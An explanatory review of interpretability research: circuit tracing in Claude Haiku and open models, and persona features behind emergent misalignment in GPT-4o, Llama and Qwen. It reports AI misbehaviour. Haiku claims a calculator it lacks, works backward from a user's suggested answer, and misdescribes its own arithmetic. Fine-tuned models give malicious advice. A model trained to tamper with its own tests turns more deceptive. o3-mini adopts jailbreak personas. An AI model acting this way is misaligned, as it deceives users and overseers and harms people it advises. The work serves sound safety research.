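A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce Sacramento, so this is good evidence that Haiku uses a Texas step on this prompt. Features for places that are not US states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features fit less naturally into this circuit. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on automating such analyses, cites very similar steps in the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and notes that people found the steps in both models by reading graphs by hand.

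### Planning a rhyme

The team gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. The team had expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

When the second line was written up to "starving", the original model completed it with "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the rabbit features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. It also changed the middle of the line, so that the model continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of a comparison with an animal. Steering at positions in the prompt other than the line break had no effect.

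The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole second line 500 times. With no features changed, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". After they switched on features for "green", 73% ended in "green". They repeated a similar test on 25 random poems, switching on features for either "rabbit" or "green", and report that the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

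This is decent evidence that something at the line break helps determine how the model builds the next line. But the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the transcoder lacks the relevant features, or the model doesn't always plan. The steering was also extreme, at ten to fifteen times the highest activation in the ordinary run. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), its summary for general readers, leaves out the qualification about half the poems and states that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead".

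### Adding 36 and 59

Feature labels are easier to check for addition, because the researchers could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Haiku used several routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, followed by a feature for a sum near 92. Another handled only the last digits, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, followed by features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

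When the team reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route collapsed while the rough route stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had added the 9 to itself. The same reasoning would predict 92 after reversing the features for 9, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact digits.

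The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that contain no sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, and the model predicts that year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This makes the label more convincing than one based only on sums, since it could be used to predict an effect in a quite different kind of text.

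When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described a different method, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They think Haiku learned to explain addition from human explanations and learned to do addition separately.

Even in arithmetic, the team mislabeled a feature at first. Working only from example texts, they thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They write that if they could make this mistake with arithmetic, labels for features that draw fine distinctions about refusing requests must be much less reliable.

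### Opposites in three languages

The researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the question. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

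The researchers could change each part without disturbing the others. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with ones for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. However, the synonym swap required setting the synonym features unnaturally high. It began to work at about four times the level they reached in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the researchers used six times that level.

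To see if this holds beyond one question, the team ran paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with their French and Chinese translations. They counted the features active in both versions of a paragraph and divided by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. English still has a special role, since the shared features tend to promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

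### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, the main cause of this reply is a group of features the team labels "can't answer". The chat format alone activates these features, so declining appears to be the default.

For Michael Jordan, the basketball player, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress this default. When the researchers switched those features on for the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan question only sometimes made Haiku sound unsure, and switching on the unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline. The changes also had to be large compared with ordinary activations, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

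The same circuit may explain a mistake Haiku made without any steering. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. Strongly suppressing them made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led the model to decline.

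An ordinary graph would not have revealed this mechanism, because it includes only active features, and the "can't answer" features are inactive on the Jordan question. The researchers found it by comparing two prompts and examining features that were active in only one of them. Without a guess about which features to compare, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive ones.

### Reasoning backwards from a hint

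Language models often write out steps before giving an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. To test whether Haiku actually uses the steps it writes, the team gave it an easy calculation and a hard one.

The easy problem needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained features for the square root of 64, matching the steps Haiku wrote. The hard problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. Haiku claimed to use a calculator it did not have, and the team found no trace of a calculation in the graph. They add that their method could have missed something, such as the model favouring digits that are common in cosines.

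In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. Haiku was about to multiply the cosine by 5, and the graph led from the 4 and the 5 to a value of 0.8 for the cosine, which makes the final answer 4. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the hint. On the hard calculation, Haiku's written steps consistently arrived at whatever answer the user had suggested, but on the easy one it always computed the root of 64 correctly. This experiment uses only the model's outputs, so an outsider with access to Haiku could repeat it. They would learn that the hint drives the answer, but not how.

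Lindsey et al. call the example somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear idea of what they would find. They also traced a version of Claude that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which tested the method on a case with a known answer.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes, a biased sample that shows certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Even in these cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours.

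One major cause of failure is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed and do not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that step happens when the model computes its attention pattern. The same problem affects the opposites example, in which the link from opposites to largeness runs partly through attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and add those explanations to the graphs.

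Error terms cause other tracing failures. When the team gave Haiku a scrambled request for software that steals passwords, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

Feature splitting, which affected the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, is a problem here too. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem on a single prompt but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

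As with SAEs, failing to find a dangerous mechanism through circuit tracing is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. Lindsey and colleagues write that such a result should lower suspicion of a model only slightly.

### What readers can check

Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs. A reader can open the Dallas graph, follow the connections between features, and see how much of the influence comes from error terms. Each feature comes with example texts from public datasets and a list of the words it promotes, which is enough information to dispute its label or argue that it belongs in a different group. Readers can also compare the intervention results with the graphs.

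One of the printed examples of successful steering towards "rabbit" is a line ending in "a timid hare". That fits the idea of a planned concept, but the line doesn't end in the added word, so the 70% success rate may be based on a looser standard than the description implies.

Readers can try the method on other models. In 2025, Anthropic released a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The interpretability platform Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs.

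Outsiders still cannot make a new graph of Haiku. They have to trust that the transcoder was a reasonable copy of the model and that the model produced the percentages in the intervention plots. They also can't see the prompts that gave no useful insight, so they can't judge what counted as a success in the "about a quarter" figure. To check whether the Sacramento result depends on which layers the team changed, they would have to ask Anthropic to run the experiment on other layers.

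## Have the Claude circuits been found in open models?

On May 29, 2025, two months after the Haiku papers, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs for open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, mentored by researchers who led the Haiku papers. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, built the web version, where visitors can enter a prompt, get a graph, and change feature values to see how the model's answer changes.

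At launch, Neuronpedia made graphs on demand only for Gemma 2 2B (2 billion parameters), though researchers could upload graphs of other models. By spring 2026 PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library's page on Python's public package index, listed transcoders for these models:

- Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders
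- Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.6B to 14B, per-layer only
- Gemma 3, from 270 million parameters to 27B, per-layer only
- GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cross-layer

The larger cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 has 2.5 million features, a twelfth as many as the one for Haiku. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention.

### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

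Researchers can test circuit tracing on a behavior whose mechanism they already partly know. Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two co-authors had traced the model's ability to choose a later year to particular MLP neurons, which raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

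Goodfire built a graph for this prompt and took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten leading answers. It then ran about a hundred prompts with other starting years. For each feature, it summed everything the feature writes to later layers and took the dot product of that sum with each year's vector u(t) to see which years the feature promoted.

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. The top feature for the answer "18" is active before later dates in chronologies, including one in Roman numerals, and it promotes years above 12. But it promotes much the same years whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 after a starting year of 90. Someone who had only the graph and the example texts would probably have labelled it "later than the starting year", which is not what it does in this task.

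Other features were oddly narrow. One had an effect only when the starting year was 11, the year in the prompt Goodfire used to pick the features. Another, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, favoured small numbers, the reverse of what the task needs. Many of the transcoder's features seem to handle special cases, unlike the neurons from the 2023 study, which seem to follow a general rule. Goodfire suspects that choosing features from a single prompt let in some distractors. A typical Haiku graph also describes a single prompt. Goodfire also warns that its scoring method was designed for neurons, each of which writes only one vector.

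### Same method or another route

Researchers have looked for the Haiku circuits in open models in two ways. Some train or download transcoders and follow Anthropic's procedure. Others use simpler tools, such as probes, steering with average differences, or activation patching, which replaces an internal state in one run with that from another.

Agreement from a different tool is stronger evidence, because studies that share a method also share its errors. A transcoder can miss a concept in Gemma for the same reason that it misses one in Haiku, and people who have seen Anthropic's diagrams may group features to match them. As an invented example, suppose a graph shows a middle step in 90% of models that use one and, wrongly, in 30% of models that don't. If the odds that a model uses the step start out even, one graph showing it raises them to 3 to 1. If a second graph always makes the same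 errors as the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If a different technique with the same error rates but unrelated errors also finds the step, they rise to 9 to 1.

### Two-hop recall

Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin" through an intermediate step, Texas. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* hosts a public graph of Gemma 2 2B on the same prompt. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write that Gemma 2 2B's circuits for this kind of reasoning look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model. They don't measure the similarity, and Ameisen works at Anthropic. Llama 3.1 8B also has similar steps.

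The closest match found without a transcoder is in a vision-language model. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the model saw the Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division containing that country's capital. It answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When the researchers changed only the internal components related to the country, leaving the flag and question the same, the answer became "Athens, Attica". They tried 40 such cases with six types of question, and kept tokens from the final answer out of the components they changed so that they were not simply inserting the new answer. Changing the country alone could redirect the answer, and changing the capital as well gave better control. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California is the same kind of test.

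*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on chains of up to four facts look up the intermediate entities layer by layer. The models learned to do this only with a lot of training data. The researchers trained a probe for each step, then ran pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate entity and measured how much that entity's information affected the answer.

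The presence of some kind of intermediate step is the best supported of the four Haiku findings, but the order of the steps is less settled. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that recall is probabilistic. In this account, context accumulated across the text can bring up a later fact while the model is still working on an earlier one, and each can make the other more likely. This would fit the weaker direct link from Dallas to "Austin" in Haiku's graph.

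### Planning a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen separate two claims in Anthropic's rhyme result. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. For example, a model that represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" is planning backward only if that representation also helps produce "is".

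They looked for both in five Qwen3 models, using Anthropic's method. The easier test was a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14B model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The graphs contained features for the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made even the 4B and 8B models much better at it.

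Couplets were harder. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, and its graphs showed a different process from Haiku's. The model starts the second line with little planning, detects near the end that a rhyme is due, and takes the sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning.

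To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model finish both. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the steered lines didn't lead up to it any better than the unsteered ones. The larger models did sometimes prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Three other studies examined where in the couplet the rhyme information is located. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) steered four small models with cross-layer transcoder features. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes and activation patching.

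| Study | Open models | Method | Does the line break control the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Anthropic's | Partly, in the 8B and 14B models, with little backward planning |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B–2.6B | Transcoder features, then patching | Not found |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Average-difference steering | Clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
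| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and patching | Only in Gemma 3 27B |

Ma and Rui tested models on pairs of couplets whose first lines ended in different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran each model on the "fright" line but replaced its internal state at one token with the state from the "fear" run. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the line break in all layers at once moved the rhyme to the new sound in 67% of lines. In the other 13 models, the figure was between 0 and 7%. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but the models did not use that information. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples of each.

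In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depends on the state at the last word of the first line until about layer 30, and on the state at the line break after that. Five attention heads (units that each move information between positions) in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this transfer. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. These heads recovered 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. Anthropic's Haiku graphs froze attention, so they could not show steps like these.

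Maar and colleagues conclude that models plan from 1B parameters upward. This does not necessarily contradict Hanna and Ameisen, because the two studies use different standards for what counts as planning. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model Maar and colleagues tried, but the model needs that word to know what to rhyme with, so steering there is close to editing the prompt. Their better evidence comes from deleting the first line and the final word and having the model complete what remained. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The Haiku result suggests that the model built the whole line towards its ending, but a line can contain a hint of its ending without that.

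Jacopin did not find the effect, but used a different method from Anthropic's. Anthropic started from a completed line and traced back to the features behind it, whereas Jacopin searched for features that write rhyming words and may have missed a plan stored in another form. The library supports three of the transcoder sets Jacopin used, so a closer replication may be possible on larger hardware than the single consumer graphics card in this study.

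When Jacopin steered at the line break and let Gemma 2 2B write the next line, 703 of 720 lines began with the added word, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. To rule out a bad choice of features as the cause, Jacopin then replaced the model's whole state at the line break with the state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin calls the plan "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted Anthropic. A 2B model may lack a circuit that Haiku has.

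Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, however, since Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Tokenization might matter, because Gemma's tokenizer gives the comma and the line break separate tokens, while those of Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also separate them and show no effect. A few open models have a planning site similar to Haiku's, and most don't. The models that have one mostly keep a rhyme sound there. Anthropic's stronger claim, that Haiku holds a particular word such as "rabbit" and builds the line towards it, has much less support.

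Jacopin's paper also describes an error in an earlier analysis, which had found rhyme features active just before the rhyming word. The code had read the activations from the wrong point in the network, and at the right point they were exactly zero. Anyone with the code could have caught this error, but people outside Anthropic have no way to catch a similar one in the Haiku experiments.

### Addition by parallel pathways

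Haiku added 36 and 59 using one route for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Goodfire noticed that some of the features GPT-2 small uses to compare years resemble those Anthropic described in Haiku. One promotes numbers ending in 5 or 0. Another responds mainly to starting years ending in 1 and promotes numbers ending in 2. A third promotes even numbers after odd starting years, but it responds most strongly to words such as "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. These features show that a small open model also tracks last digits, though it was choosing a later year, not adding.

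Goodfire also points to Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. Position along the spring can give a number's approximate size, and position around a turn can give its last digit if each turn covers ten numbers. A single helix could therefore supply both of Haiku's routes. The study didn't use transcoders, so it is evidence from a different method that models separate size from digits. Unlike Anthropic's experiment reversing the features for numbers ending in 6, it doesn't show two pathways that researchers can disrupt independently, so the addition circuit is at best partly confirmed.

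A direct test would take little compute. Someone could run all 10,000 two-number sums through one of the supported models, pick out the features that depend only on last digits, and check whether reversing them changes the answer's last digit but not its rough size.

### Shared features across languages

In Haiku, several languages often shared features for meaning, especially in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used Anthropic's type of transcoder to test this in English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese. The researchers compared models trained on four mixtures of text, with English making up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20%. Outsiders can't vary Claude's training data this way.

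They measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread over the languages, using entropy. In its usual form this is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

where each p is the share of the feature's activity that falls in one language. A feature active only in French has an entropy of 0, one split equally between two languages has 0.69, and one spread equally over all five has 1.61, the maximum. Entropy was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the output, which matches the pattern in Haiku. Determiners and prepositions were exceptions, with circuits that stayed mostly specific to one language.

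*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same three phases and adds that a small set of features in the final layers controls the output language. By changing those features, researchers could suppress one language and make the model answer in another, regardless of the prompt's language. This resembles Anthropic's swap of language features in Haiku. The survey's account is so close to the five-language study that it probably describes the same work, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

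The survey also notes an older disagreement between studies suggesting that models translate everything into English internally and studies that found structures shared by many languages. Haiku showed some of both, with shared features that favoured English. Middle layers shared across languages also appear in open research models, but the clearest evidence comes from transcoders. A flaw common to transcoders could produce the same pattern in Haiku and in the models that seem to confirm it.

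## Are there misaligned persona features in GPT-4o and in open models?

The Haiku circuits concern ordinary tasks such as adding and rhyming. OpenAI has published a finding about harmful behaviour in GPT-4o, and other groups have since looked for the same thing in open models.

The finding builds on a result published in 2025 by Jan Betley and co-authors, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way sometimes fantasise about world domination or choose Hitler as a dinner guest. Betley and co-authors called the effect emergent misalignment, a term that now covers any broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

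In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation, based on GPT-4o's internals, for why training on bad code can make a model malicious in general. Pre-training text contains many characters, including villains, and a model that learns to predict the text may learn to represent them. Some of these characters would give wrong answers, so fine-tuning on wrong answers would strengthen the representation of such a character, and the model would also take on that character's other traits. The team calls the representations of such characters misaligned persona features.

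### How OpenAI searched GPT-4o

The team first reproduced the behaviour with new data. It had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. For a question about nosebleeds after using a sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand.

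GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on each set of wrong answers, but not after training on any set of correct ones. After training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

To measure misalignment, the researchers put 44 questions to each model and had a second model, also GPT-4o, rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was. The misalignment score is the share of answers rated 4 or 5. They threw out refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers and sampled again.

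The search inside the model used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training to find what changed. The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the residual stream at GPT-4o's middle layer, with 64 latents active per token. The training text was 136 billion tokens of pre-training data, because the team expected the important representations to form before the model learned to chat. The search had four steps:

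1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the 44 questions, and compute each latent's average activation in both. The difference, Δ = (average after) − (average before), gives the ranking. The team averaged Δ over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.
2. Take the top 1,000 latents and steer the original GPT-4o with each, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector in that layer.
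3. Keep the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment. Steer with each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and choose the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten latents that control misalignment most strongly, and test whether subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.

The 10% limit matters because steering a model strongly enough in almost any direction garbles its text, and garbled text can contain alarming phrases by accident. The researchers also steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting the ones they selected, so a latent could not be selected just because its label sounded sinister.

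The activation ranking was a rough filter. The final ten latents ranked between 10th and 573rd, with six outside the top 200.

### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10, which the team calls the toxic persona latent, had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pre-training text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two German airmen joking about the people they had shot at. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits.

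The researchers tested the second observation on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. The latent's peak activation was higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a randomly chosen jailbreak without a persona 93% of the time. These results are better evidence for the label than a list of top examples.

Adding the latent's direction made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them better behaved. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but less so in the one trained on bad legal information. According to a footnote, when steering is strong enough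 to produce misalignment, the answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

Steering alone doesn't show that fine-tuning works through this direction, so the team also measured how well the original GPT-4o predicted the fine-tuning answers when steered towards the toxic persona. The prediction loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong answers would therefore tend to turn this latent up even if nothing else in the model changed. This is one of the more convincing parts of the study because the result could easily have gone the other way.

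The title's claim that persona features "control" emergent misalignment is still slightly oversimplified. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire (#31) did. Six of the ten latents relate to sarcasm in some way. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and none of their profiles matched that of any single latent.

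Some evidence for personas comes from model-written text alone. The team also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. In its chain of thought, the model sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy persona" or mentioned "AntiGPT" and "DAN", two well-known jailbreak characters. The model can't have copied these characters from example answers, because its only feedback was a numerical reward.

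### Early warning and realignment

Wang and colleagues suggest using the toxic persona latent as an early warning during training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect data. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the data was subtly wrong health advice or three-quarters was insecure code. The latent's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

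In a second case, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on code that cheated by tampering with its own tests or hard-coding the answers. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive on other evaluations, and the latent was more active than in a control model. Testing only on the 44 questions would have missed these differences.

The latent also separated all the misaligned models the team examined from all the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. To use a latent as a warning, a developer would have to pick the right one before knowing what the model would do wrong.

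The researchers tested part of this by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading the top 100 labels might well have noticed them. But the researchers don't know how to do the steering step without a known behaviour to grade. They call the study a relatively easy case, because the bad behaviour was already known, was easy to provoke and came from a short, narrow round of training.

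Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse in these experiments. Training on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same number of training steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal, and the model realigned with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. The toxic persona latent also stayed above its original level after the health training. A few hundred good examples can apparently suppress the general misalignment without undoing all the effects of the bad examples.

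OpenAI published its datasets, evaluation questions and grading instructions. Anyone able to fine-tune GPT-4o through the API can use them to check how the misalignment appears and how it goes away, but checking the results about latents requires access to the model's activations.

### What OpenAI found next

The June study looked only at latents that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. Many of the useful ones respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. Latent #-1, whose activity fell most, is more active than any other latent on the marker that opens an assistant's message.

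Turning latent #-1 back up brought every misaligned model below 1% on the misalignment score, with under 1% incoherent answers. Steering with any of the other realigning latents made the answers less coherent. However, many of the best realigning latents had little effect when the researchers subtracted them from ordinary GPT-4o. The post concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona latent and related latents drive it. On this account, bad training strengthens a villainous persona and weakens the model's usual helpful character.

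The other follow-up changed how the team picks candidates. A latent can become more active after fine-tuning without having anything to do with the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is the average over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the answer's log-loss, which measures how the loss would change if the activations moved slightly. A high δ means that the direction was active on the prompt and makes the answer more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g · d is −0.3 for a malicious answer and that the activations lie 2 units further along d than average. Then δ = 0.6, so removing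 the direction would raise the log-loss by about 0.6 and cut the answer's probability to roughly 55% of what it was. If δ is −0.2 for a harmless answer to the same prompt, the gap of 0.8 makes the latent a candidate cause of the malicious answer.

The method needs only one model, as long as it sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair to the same prompt, from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information. The method's top 100 latents included more that could steer models towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation increase did.

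The researchers repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, using 148 pairs. The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent in either top 100. They call it "provocative" because it responds to heated political argument and its steered answers are aggressive and extreme. That is rather different from a villain's quoted speech, so the "persona" explanation may depend partly on which latents a search finds.

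### The same search in open models

In May 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were working on the same idea in Anthropic's Fellows programme, mentored by Jack Lindsey of the Haiku papers. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) describes what they had found in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and compared activations at the last token before the answer begins. For each layer, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and selected the 200 SAE features whose directions were most similar to the difference. To see which of these features mattered, they steered the original model with them while it answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet with $500 in it, and recorded how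 the probability of the bad option changed. This test takes little compute but is crude, since a feature that merely favours the letter A would also affect the result, as they point out.

Llama had a feature that responded to prompts asking for an evil version of DAN, and steering with it produced an answer wishing for a nuclear meltdown. Another feature responded to accounts of psychological abuse, and steering with it produced an answer in which a ruler wanted to isolate anyone who disobeyed. Qwen had features for sadism, fictional villains and sarcasm. Setting ten such features to zero in one layer of each model made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

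Two details in the post are relevant to OpenAI's claims. Many of these features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less. The post calls this confusing and guesses, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses bad features so strongly that any further training releases them a little. This strengthening would make a warning system based on one feature harder to calibrate. The post also reports that an SAE trained only on pre-training text found substantially fewer misalignment features than SAEs trained partly on chats. OpenAI's SAE was trained only on pre-training text and still found them, perhaps because it had 16 times as many latents and more than 200 times as much training data.

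In reply to a reader's question, one author repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. All ten highlighted Llama features were in the top 200 every time. For Qwen, five of the ten were in the top 200 all three times, and nine were there at least twice.

Arditi and Chen released their SAEs, and Neuronpedia hosts them with a steering interface. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn used them in a larger study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. It examined the same two models and two of Google's, using Gemma Scope SAEs for the Google models.

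| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | The same two, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Latents in the SAE | 2.1 million | About 131,000 | About 131,000, or 262,000 for Gemma 3 |
| Bad training data | Wrong advice in eight fields; insecure code | Bad medical advice | Subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice |
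| Models compared | Before and after bad training | Before and after bad training | One trained on bad answers, one on good answers |
| Prompts for the comparison | 44 evaluation questions | Medical questions | 44 evaluation questions |
| Shortlist | Top 1,000 | Top 200 | Top 200 for each field |
| How they narrowed it | Steering, then labels | Labels, relevance ratings by Claude and steering | Labels, then steering |
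| Features reported | 10 | 10 per model | 25 |

Comparing a model trained on bad medical answers with one trained on good medical answers is an improvement because it cancels out any strengthening of a feature that both kinds of training cause. This solves much of the problem that had puzzled Arditi and Chen.
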